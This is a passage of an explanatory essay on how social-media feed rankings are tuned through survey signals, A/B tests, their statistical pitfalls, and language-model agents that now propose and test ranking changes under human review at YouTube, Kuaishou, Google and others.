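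For Twitter in early 2023, the study establishes claim (a), that the selected feed shows different content. It provides much less evidence about (b). Milli and colleagues note that the changes in how readers feel may not last. Someone who feels worse about the other party right after reading an angry post may feel as they did before by the next morning.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X users' feeds with their values instead of their wishes about single posts. It collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to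 1. The values that X's ranking amplified correlated with users' stated values at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own values well. The match was weaker for posts they replied to, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts to argue with them, the ranking algorithm learns from the replies, and the feed then shows them more posts to argue with. Their evidence for this is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if the share refers to the 961 actions they could label. They also rely on the weight Twitter gave to replies in 2023 to interpret feeds from 2024. They acknowledge that the loop still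 needs a causal test. If it exists, it too could run without changing anyone's preferences, because someone who has always argued with strangers could start it.

### Training the ranking on survey answers

People in the industry reply to such findings that companies already ask users what they want and build the answers into the ranking. Surveys about single posts avoid the noise of surveys about the whole product, because a company can train a model to predict each user's answer for each post, just as it predicts likes. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were doing this. The practice may be less common elsewhere, and a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls it "far from pervasive".

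The predictions can be rough, and one platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of the survey also affects the answers, since most people will agree that a post was worth their time if the question sets a low enough standard. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

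Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers of short videos how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules classified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A small model, trained on the survey answers and using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, raised this to 63.2%. Meta then added the small model's score to the value formula as another term. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that every use of the model it deployed improved its top-level retention metric, but doesn't give the size of the gain.

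A second team at Meta designed a survey question with retention in mind. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with answers to two older questions, on whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests. They then trained models to predict whether a user would come back and watch videos the next day. Without any survey answers, the model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while neither of the older questions made a significant difference.

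That result can be consistent with the gains from the interest survey. A person's opinion of one video may add little to the company's other data for predicting whether that person comes back tomorrow. Using predicted opinions to reorder every video that millions of people see is a much bigger intervention, and it may still affect retention.

Bakhshi and colleagues also tested their question in a live ranking. Their system raised videos if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76 and lowered them if it was below 0.38. Over a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the true gain could be close to zero. Likes became slightly more frequent and skips slightly less frequent. Complaints changed much more, as the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. The researchers state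 that two weeks of data don't establish any longer-run value to users.

### Whether the surveys replace the business metric

Both of Meta's survey models adjust the existing ranking score, and Meta presents retention as part of the evidence that each one succeeded. The surveys added a new prediction target to the inner loop, while return visits remained one of the measures used to judge versions in the outer loop.

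*Retentive Relevance* also used retention to choose its survey question. The team chose a question about returning over one about whether a video was worth the user's time, because the former better predicted return visits. But the rejected question is arguably more informative about whether a feed serves its users, since someone could truthfully say they are "very likely" to return and still wish the feed didn't tempt them to.

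Companies don't always choose survey questions for the sake of retention. Former Facebook employees cited by Cunningham and colleagues say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Writers in Lawfare with long experience at and around large platforms also dispute that companies optimise for engagement alone. They argue that a company has to look after its platform's health if it wants the platform to last. This gives companies a commercial reason to care about users, but only as long as the interests of the company and its users coincide.

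Users' interests and Meta's may often coincide. Fewer reports and fewer "not interested" clicks are probably good for users whatever Meta's reasons were, and a change that raises retention by removing clickbait is better than one that raises it by adding clips that are hard to stop watching. If using a survey signal made users more satisfied but brought them back less often, Meta would have to choose between satisfaction and retention, and its choice would show which it puts first. Neither of Meta's accounts describes such a case.

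## How an A/B test decides which version ships

A company that tracks watch time, return visits, complaints and survey answers will often find in an A/B test that a change improves some of them and worsens others, and it then has to decide whether to launch the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about these tests with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and the largest run over 100,000. A test usually lasts between three days and three months, and across 13 organisations most tests lasted two weeks or less.

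### One test from start to finish

An app with a billion users might test the engineer's model that favours finished clips by giving it to 10% of them and using another 10% as the comparison group. Software assigns people at random, for example by putting each account number and the name of the test through a formula with an unpredictable result. Everyone stays in the same group throughout the test, because the company wants to see whether people come back, and it couldn't link that to either version if they switched at every visit. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how much free time people have.

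After two weeks, the company compares average watch time, $\bar Y$, in the two groups. It also calculates a standard error, which indicates how much the difference would vary by chance if the company repeated the test with other users:

$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y_{\text{new}} - \bar Y_{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{new}}^2}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}^2}{n_{\text{old}}}}$$

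Here s is the standard deviation of watch time within a group and n is the number of users in it. Suppose the estimated gain is 0.06% and the standard error is 0.015%. The true gain probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, between 0.03% and 0.09%. If the standard deviation of watch time is as large as the average, a standard error this small requires about 89 million users in each group, and halving it would require four times as many. Companies need fewer users if they adjust for how much each person watched before the test, but only very large platforms can reliably detect a gain of 0.05%.

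The company also has to decide in advance when to stop the test, or use a method designed for repeated checks. If an analyst looks at the result every day and stops as soon as it seems good, each look gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026), many commercial testing platforms don't protect against this by default.

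Watch time is rarely the only measure. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule behind launch recommendations at Spotify. A change must improve at least one success metric without worsening any guardrail metric beyond a set limit or causing a clear deterioration in anything else the team tracks. The test must also pass quality checks, such as whether the two groups have the expected sizes. In one example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. It uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, so that music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts, and also tracks the share of users whose app crashes.

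Guardrails protect only what a company has chosen to measure, and only against losses large enough to detect. If each of 50 launches reduced podcast listening by 0.1%, and each loss was too small for its test to detect, podcast listening would fall by nearly 5% in total.

People then review the results. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies weigh the estimates alongside costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture. Some changes that don't work still launch. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 300 work. If its tests detect 85% of the working ideas and wrongly pass 5% of the others, it launches 255 changes that work and 35 that don't, so about 12% of its launches have no true effect. Schultzberg and Frånberg derive the same figure from these assumptions.

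### Repeated launches as a search

If $V_t$ is the current version of the composite and $V'$ is a candidate, a simplified launch rule is:

$$V_{t+1} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } \hat\Delta(V', V_t) > c \text{ and every guardrail holds} \\ V_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The company adopts the candidate if its estimated gain exceeds a threshold, c, and otherwise keeps the current version. The next test starts from whichever version it kept. Repeating this rule amounts to a search through possible versions, and *A/B Agent* (2026) represents that search as a tree growing from an initial baseline.

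If 200 launches each truly raise the metric by 0.05%, together they raise it by about 10.5%, since $1.0005^{200} \approx 1.105$. Side effects can build up in the same way. If each launch also made a session slightly harder to end, reviewers could approve all 200 without seeing a change large enough to discuss.

This procedure resembles hill climbing, a search method that tries small changes and keeps any that improve the result. It can get stuck on a version that no small change improves, even if a very different version would be better. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (2018) describes simulations of a web page with 512 possible layouts. Hill climbing examined only about 42 of them, but it found the best layout just 35% of the time. Running the search from five random starting points would raise the chance to nearly 90%. A company can't easily do the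 same, because it would have to show users a random feed and improve it from there.

A company has only a noisy estimate of whether a new version improves its metric, so it sometimes ships one that makes the metric worse without noticing. Test results also depend on when the test runs. Tastes, rival apps and the supply of videos change between tests, and a launched feed may change the users on whom the company tests the next one. A version that failed in March could therefore win in October unchanged. The changes tested don't have to be small, and engineers can replace an entire ranking model at once, as X did in 2026.

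A/B testing is also often compared to evolution. Versions vary, the company keeps some of them, and later versions inherit what it kept, so a trait can persist without anyone having wanted it. But mutations arise whether or not they will be useful, while engineers propose changes they expect to work and can study records of failed changes. A company also usually develops one main version instead of a large population, and its managers can redefine success whenever they like.

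A/B testing also differs from natural selection in timing. A trait that helps an animal in its first weeks but leaves it unable to breed will tend to disappear, but a feature that raises watch time for two weeks and drives people away after a year will pass a two-week test. The company has to discover the damage some other way.

### The winner's curse

The 10.5% figure assumes that each launch really added 0.05%. A company has only estimates of these gains, and the estimates for launched changes are too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass the test if luck raised its result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

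A company can correct for it by pulling each estimate towards the average of past tests. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the true effects of many changes average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, the best guess for one change is:

$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,\hat\Delta$$

If τ is 0.03%, the fraction for the estimate of 0.06% with its standard error of 0.015% is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.000225), or 0.8, so the best guess is 0.048%. If the same 0.06% estimate came from a smaller test with a standard error of 0.03%, the fraction would be one half and the best guess 0.03%. Over 200 launches, a team that compounded raw estimates of 0.06% would report a rise of 12.7%, while the estimates corrected with the 0.8 fraction would give 10.1%.

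*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections of this kind on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with a new sample, using the repeat results as a stand-in for the true effects. Shrinking all the estimates by the standard method reduced the average error by about 12% but cut some real large gains too much. A variant that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by about 21%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) cautions that the right correction depends on the purpose, since the best method for estimating the size of a gain may not be the best for picking the better version.

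### When part of a gain comes from changed users

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a gain doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a new version raises watch time by 1% in both weeks of a test because it suits people's existing tastes a little better. In the second week, it adds another 2% because people have also developed a taste for what it shows. The total gain is 1% in the first week and 3% in the second, so the company sees an average gain of 2%, half of which comes from the change in people's tastes.

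A version that raised watch time by 2% in both weeks just by loading faster would get the same result as the version that changed users' tastes. If the company launches any version that raises watch time by at least 1.5%, the taste-changing version passes only because it changed those tastes, so the change is an effect the version was selected for.

Weekly figures would show the gain growing, but that alone doesn't prove that users changed. The model may have gathered more data about them, or a holiday may have fallen in the second week. To separate the parts, the company needs to know how people with different recent experience respond to the same feed. Call the old feed A and the new one B, and suppose these are the average minutes watched in week two:

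| Feed during the previous week | Feed now | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100 |
| A | B | 101 |
| B | B | 103 |

Writing Y(h, f) for the watch time of people who have been using feed h and now see feed f, the gap between the test groups splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y(B,B) - Y(A,A)}_{3} = \underbrace{Y(A,B) - Y(A,A)}_{1\ \text{(immediate)}} + \underbrace{Y(B,B) - Y(A,B)}_{2\ \text{(changed users)}}$$

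An ordinary test measures how long people watch with feed A (100 minutes) and with feed B (103 minutes). It can't measure how long people watch just after moving from A to B (101 minutes), because nobody in the test has done so. The company can measure this by giving both groups feed B after the test. If B had won only by loading faster, both groups would now watch for the same amount of time. If B had changed its users, the original B group would still watch about two minutes more.

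The feed that both groups see after the test affects whether differences in their tastes show up in their behavior. Suppose B gave people a taste for serial stories, and the company then returned everyone to A, which rarely shows serials. The two groups might behave alike even though their tastes differed.

### Google's measurements of learned ad blindness

Google has used this method on search ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads people had already seen affected their willingness to click on later ones. They call a learned tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness" and its opposite "sightedness". In a typical study, they showed one group a different selection of ads from a control group for about three months, then treated both groups identically. They attributed any remaining difference between the groups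 to what people had experienced during the test.

That design gives no answer until the test ends, so the researchers added a way to follow the change as it happened. Each day they drew a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the old selection, and showed them the new one for that day only. This let the researchers measure how people accustomed to the old selection responded to the new one, which an ordinary test does not show. They then compared these people with those who had been seeing the new selection all along. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in a browser, so the team called this a cookie-day experiment.

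*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. People's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. Whether they became more or less willing depended on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were.

Because browsers lose cookies, some people asked whether the effect was limited to users whose cookies survive for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely because ad quality reliably predicted the effect, which would be a strange coincidence if cookie survival explained it. They also found that the effects varied sensibly with the strength of the treatment.

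Once Google accounted for users learning to ignore ads, it reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The researchers report that both users and the business benefited, although a short test might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

This is strong evidence for claim (b), in the broad sense that what a ranking shows can change how people later behave. The change was probably closer to a new expectation than a new preference, because people had learned how often an ad was worth a click. The work also bears on claim (c), because Google used its findings to build a measure for judging later changes to the ads system by their predicted long-term effects. A new version could then score well partly because it would make people more willing to click. Google deliberately made this change in its users part of the criterion, although few people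 would object to a company earning clicks with better ads.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test of notifications that lasted more than a year. The company sent some users only the relevant notifications. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. A two-week test would have counted against the change. People may have learned that a notification from Facebook was now worth opening, but this comparison is harder to interpret than Google's. The groups were still getting different notifications at the end, so the result combines anything people had learned with the direct effect of the notifications.

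Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse for some users. These users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, which could look like engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Two test groups can see different feeds even after the test ends and they use the same system, if that system learns from each user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a short-video app in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers traced the lasting gap to the recommender, which had learned that these users already liked celebrity content, rather than to a change in their tastes. To rule out this explanation, a company would have to show both groups the same videos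 after the test, or erase what the system learned about them during it.

### Effects that arrive after the test

Companies have some reason to trust short tests. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought effects rarely change direction later. But two months is short compared with the years people spend on an app, and systematic public evidence is scarce. The known exceptions also include changes to content-quality signals, such as Facebook's clickbait filters, and these signals are an important part of feed ranking.

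The size of an effect can change greatly over time even if its direction stays the same. The experts estimated that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up along a smooth curve, a two-week test captures only a little over a quarter of it. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. At Pinterest, by contrast, badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

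Since companies can't wait a year for every decision, they rely on early measures that predicted later ones in past tests. Teams can exploit these measures, even unintentionally. Suppose engagement on day 7 has reliably predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that figure would then no longer be a reliable predictor. Short tests also include too many heavy users, because someone who opens the app once a month may not open it during the test.

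Tests can run much longer. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) analysed a nine-year experiment in which Facebook kept ads out of some users' feeds. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in how much people with and without ads benefited from Facebook. Such long tests require engineers to maintain a separate version for years, and some users miss out on changes that the company considers improvements.

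### When the audience changes

A short test can mislead even with an unlimited number of users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models an app that new people join every period while others leave for good. In one example, the current feed serves half of the newcomers well, with a quality of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half badly, with a quality of 0.25. People are less likely to leave if the quality is high, though some are more likely to leave than others for reasons the system can't observe. Because well-served people stay longer, they make up three quarters of the audience.

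A developer now tests a version that lowers the quality for the well-served half to about 0.70 and raises it for the others to about 0.44. Ma's formulas give these results, with total users expressed as a multiple of the number who join per period:

| | Old version | New version during the test | New version in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
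| Total users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

Average quality rises and fewer people leave during the test, so the developer launches the new version. In the long run, both measures are worse than before and the app has about 3.5% fewer users, because the average stay of well-served people falls from 10.7 periods to 9.0, while that of the others rises only from 3.6 to 4.7. The test lasts one period, which is too short for the loss of those long stays to outweigh the early improvement.

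In this model, the mix of people who stay changes, but their tastes don't. This can also distort a comparison in which both groups see the same feed. If version B drives away casual users, those who remain will watch more than the other group on any feed, even if B didn't change any of them. A company therefore has to keep counting everyone it originally assigned, including those who left. Ma's model is deliberately simple and doesn't show how often real launches go wrong in this way.

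### Testing a new version inside the old system

Most people still use the old version during a test, and that affects how the new one performs. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as:

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^*$$

Here $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the gain a company measures when a share ρ of its users has the new version, and $\tau^*$ is the gain after everyone has it and users, creators and models have adjusted. If ρ is 1%, creators have little reason to make videos that suit the new ranking, and a video that only the new version favours may never find enough viewers to become popular. Engineers also train both versions largely on logs of how people responded to the old feed. All three effects tend to make the new version look worse in the test than it would after a full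 launch.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, give two examples of this bias. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but brought a gain afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to fit. Changes to a ranking model's objective produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao published no figures for these examples, so they don't show how large the bias usually is.

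Users in one group can also affect users in the other. If the new version leads people to send more clips to friends who still have the old one, watch time rises in both groups and the measured difference shrinks. This kind of interference can exaggerate a gain too. If the new version brings its users more replies from popular authors, who have limited time to write them, some of those replies would otherwise have gone to the comparison group. That part of the measured advantage would disappear once everyone had the new version.

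A company can reduce these problems by training each version only on data from its own group, though this is expensive. It can also raise the new version's share of users to 50% before deciding, to see whether the gain grows.

These biases affect which changes in users a launch rule can reward. A taste that spreads among friends, or that grows as creators make more videos of a certain kind, will hardly show up in a test on 1% of users. But if people develop a taste on their own within a few days and immediately watch more because of it, almost all of the extra watch time during the test will count in the new version's favour.

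## Handing the search for better versions to software

A company that ranks posts with a weighted sum has to pick the weights. An engineer can do this by hand, testing a few values of the comment weight w on live users and using the results to choose the next ones. According to *A/B Agent*, an experienced engineer needs several hours to read one typical experiment and decide on the next settings. Ten weights with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, and the best weights may change whenever a model does. Companies have therefore given more of the search to software. At first the software chose only numbers, but by 2026 it was also writing the changes to be tested.

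### Tuning weights by Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or other resources. Facebook has used it to run dozens of optimisations through live experiments, including one that tuned a ranking system, according to *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017). People list the settings that may vary and the range for each. The software then uses the results so far to choose what to test next.

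Suppose a company has tested comment weights of 1, 3 and 5, and the best of them raised watch time by 0.10%. The software fits a statistical model to these results, typically one that assumes similar weights have similar effects. For each untested weight, the model gives a predicted gain, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is small near the tested weights and large far from them. The software then calculates how much each weight can be expected to improve on the best result so far, f:

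$$EI = (\mu - f)\,N(z) + \sigma\,n(z) \qquad\text{where}\qquad z = \frac{\mu - f}{\sigma}$$

N(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and n(z) is the height of the curve at z. Two candidates might compare like this:

| Comment weight | Predicted gain (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.023% |

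The software tests 10 next, even though it predicts a smaller gain there. The result might be far better than predicted, and if it isn't, the company has lost one test. The software then updates its model with the result and repeats the calculation.

A/B tests give only noisy estimates of f and the guardrail metrics. The Facebook method allows for this by averaging over the possible true values behind the earlier results. Software commonly accounts for a guardrail by multiplying the expected improvement by the chance that the candidate stays within it. If weight 10 has a 50% chance of keeping complaints within the limit and weight 4 has a 95% chance, their scores become 0.012% and 0.013%, so the software tests 4 instead of 10.

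This kind of search can only adjust settings that people have listed. It can find a better value for w, but it can't add a new term to the formula.

### YouTube's two agents

The system that Wang and colleagues built at YouTube can do that. It uses agents, programs in which a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads code and past results, writes a change, and calls other software to train and test it. The system has the two levels described earlier, and the agents search over three parts of the configuration Φ: the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the ranking model's numbers during training), the structure of the network, and the reward (the stand-in goal for that training). Because the search includes the reward, the outer loop sets the goal that the inner loop trains towards.

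An offline agent looks for promising changes without using live traffic. It runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished ones. Engineers gave it three roles, one each for the optimiser, the structure and the reward, because an agent given the whole codebase started making things up once its input reached about 400,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Each proposal edits around ten lines of a thousand-line model definition and includes a short explanation of why the change might help. Without further instructions, the agent drifted into tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, so the engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

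To test a new optimiser or model structure, the agent trains the changed model and checks whether its prediction error falls. It can't compare two rewards that way, because each reward sets a different task. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. The agent therefore scores rewards by other measures, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people go on to watch for a long time.

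Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates, tests the top few on live users, collects the north-star metrics and ends the tests of candidates that have dropped out of the top group. Both agents share a journal of every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results, so the offline agent can avoid the kinds of change that looked good on logs but failed with users. Wang and colleagues tested how much this history helped on the optimiser task, with six runs of 70 ideas each. Agents with the full journal did much better than agents with no history, but not clearly better than agents that saw only the five best past results.

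Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics from the live tests. They also write the instructions that rank the north-star metrics by importance and set the guardrails.

### What the agents gained

Wang and colleagues report seven changes to the page where people watch videos, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Metric for the page itself |
|---|---|---|
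| New optimiser | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training made 2 times faster again | +0.01% [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09% [0.04, 0.15] |
| New network structure | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| Rewritten reward | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
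| Retuned reward | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |

Four of the seven changes clearly raised the YouTube-level metric. The two speed-ups were meant to save computing, so they didn't need to raise it. The refined structure helped its own page but had no detectable benefit for YouTube as a whole, so it may have drawn some activity from elsewhere on the site. On a second YouTube surface, a new structure raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.08% and the surface's own metric by 1.10%.

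On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the launches engineers made the usual way on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the surface-level metric. The comparison covers six months of launches and leaves out failed tests, so it doesn't show whether an agent's idea is more likely to succeed than an engineer's. The winner's curse inflates the estimates for both groups, and possibly more for the agents if they picked their winners from a larger pool.

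The pool seems to be much larger. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the manual workflow, though this count doesn't separate offline trials from live tests. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or roughly $8 per experiment if the agents ran 100 experiments a week throughout. Training and serving each recommendation model costs the same whether a person or an agent proposed it.

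### A reward that came from the logs

To rewrite the reward, the agent ran queries over user logs in search of signals that predict engagement. One of its hypotheses was that videos people share also get more watch time, and it compared shared with unshared videos to check. The reward it eventually produced multiplies the old formula by a new factor, s:

$$r_{\text{old}} = (a+b)\,c \qquad\qquad r_{\text{new}} = s\,(a+b)\,c$$

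Wang and colleagues describe s only as a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. A lower s reduces the credit the ranking model gets for everything else in the formula. Engineers had around 100 signals and combinations to consider, including watch time, survey answers and retention, and could spend months on unproductive ones.

This kind of search favors signals that predict engagement. These could include signs that someone is enjoying the videos, or signs that they find it hard to stop, a quality Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Engineers can't tell the two apart from the logs alone, and a live test helps only if its north-star metrics distinguish them. The signal at YouTube may be benign, for example if it distinguishes people who are paying attention from videos playing to an empty room. Engineers can also read the new reward, a short piece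 of code, far more easily than the ranking network.

The agents later retuned four numbers in the reward using only live results, without an offline score. Engineers had tried for several months to find values that improved both the surface-level and the YouTube-level metric, and the agents found a set in two weeks.

### Agents at other companies

Several other companies described such systems in 2026. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses *AgentX* (2026) on its main feed and its local-services business, and *A/B Agent* on shopping videos. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tune Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers NetEase's gaming-community app, and *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) covers three business lines at Tencent.

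| System | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentX* | Proposes ideas, writes code, runs and judges A/B tests, revises its own instructions | Which ideas go ahead, what to do about guardrail warnings, and what launches |
| *A/B Agent* | Designs ranking strategies and retunes them after each live test | Whether a strategy endangers the system, but not whether it is beneficial |
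| AgenticRecTune, by Wu and colleagues | Tunes weights and thresholds at three stages of ranking | Whether each A/B test may start |
| AutoLR, by Zhang and colleagues | Reads research, writes and trains models, packages the best | Which packages get an A/B test, and which launch |
| RecSys Factory, by Ao and colleagues | Runs routine jobs, diagnoses failures, proposes repairs | Whether to apply each repair |

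Three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 became live tests and ten were good enough to launch. An engineer's ideas succeed about twice as often, but each copy ran about 12 tests at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. The main-feed results add up to 0.561% more time in the app, but that figure has no confidence interval. If a useless change had a one-in-forty chance of passing its live test, about two of the ten successes would be due to chance.

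In *A/B Agent*, the software's fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.829%, with an interval from 2.38% to 7.27%. A strategy that an expert had tuned for 14 days raised it by 2.679%, with an interval from −0.22% to 5.58%. If the tests were independent and both ranges are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so the software's strategy may not have been better than the expert's. The paper also emphasises gains on all four guardrail metrics, but the interval for each gain includes zero.

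Google Discover's agents skip offline scores and learn directly from live tests. This is similar to Bayesian optimisation, except that a language model generates the settings, along with reasons for them. Wu and colleagues report that content diversity rose by 3.43% in one task, with small rises in engagement. They call the gains statistically significant but publish no confidence intervals. They also write that the workflow no longer needs human effort, although a person has to review each test before it starts.

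Tencent's system has the least evidence behind it. Ao and colleagues tried its approval process in 16 runs with two test accounts, and nine runs finished successfully. They recall that the time needed to set up a new business line fell from about 14 days to three, but they had no controlled baseline. The system also does more to assist with operations than to search for better feeds.

NetEase's agents completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and people launched nine resulting packages, again with no uncertainty intervals for the live gains. Zhang and colleagues report a fault in their own loop, which they call the KEEP ratchet. If a change improves the offline score by at least a set amount in a single run, the software keeps it and uses the changed model as the baseline for later experiments. The software doesn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so a lucky result can become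 part of the baseline. Twenty useless changes that each scored 0.001 too high would add up to a recorded improvement of 0.02 with no real improvement. The researchers recommend repeating a run before keeping a change, but they hadn't yet built that in. Engineers choose what goes to live users, so the immediate harm from the fault is wasted effort.

### When another test costs almost nothing

Cheaper tests mean more launches, so small gains add up faster, and so do side effects that no metric captures.

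A company may also have reason to launch on weaker evidence. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) models repeated launches as noisy steps towards the best value of one setting. In this model, a company that launches only when a test passes at the 5% significance level takes twice as long to get there as one that accepts results at the 40% level. The stricter rule blocks more bad steps, but it also blocks many good ones because their tests are too noisy. When test cycles are short, the company can reverse a bad step after later tests, provided the harm shows up in the metric. If a launch raises watch time by making sessions harder to end, later tests give the company no reason to reverse it.

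People also think less about each change. If a team that used to review ten results a week now reviews a hundred in the same hours, each result gets a tenth of the attention. Reviewers sometimes have information that the software lacks. Ao and colleagues kept people in the process partly because operators knew of plans or constraints, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze, that nobody had written down for the agents.

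On the other hand, software can require explanations that a busy engineer would skip. In one offline experiment, *AgentX* tested a new component that improved the accuracy score by 0.0003. The system did not count this as a success, because the training logs showed that the component had barely been active. A one-line fix made the component work as intended, and the gain rose to 0.0022. A similar rule for live tests could block a launch until there is evidence of why people watched more. That evidence would be harder to find, since the cause may lie in the users and not show up in the model's logs.

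Agents also rewrite the formulas that decide what counts as a good video. YouTube's new reward is one example. At Kuaishou, agents given the task of raising watch time added a term for what people do after watching, such as sharing, saving or replaying. The first version's gain was too small to be reliable, and the agents concluded that bait-like videos also get shared and replayed. They then counted the signal only above a threshold, adjusted its weight to how active each user was, and built the score around viewing time. Watch time rose by 0.071%. A person approved the agents' idea and could read the result.

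### What still limits the search

Agents can write changes much faster than a company can test them on users. At Kuaishou, 268 ideas failed review, 64.7% of them because another experiment or a holdout was already using the setting they needed to change. The researchers concluded that a smarter agent would help less than a tool that checks which settings are available.

A company can put one user in several tests at once if the tests change unrelated parts of the system. Conflicting tests have to split the available users, which makes each result much less reliable. In the earlier example, a test with a standard error of 0.015% measured a gain of 0.06%, and the best guess for the true gain was 0.048%. If ten conflicting tests split the same users, the standard error of each rises to about 0.047%, and the best guess for the same measured gain falls to about 0.017%.

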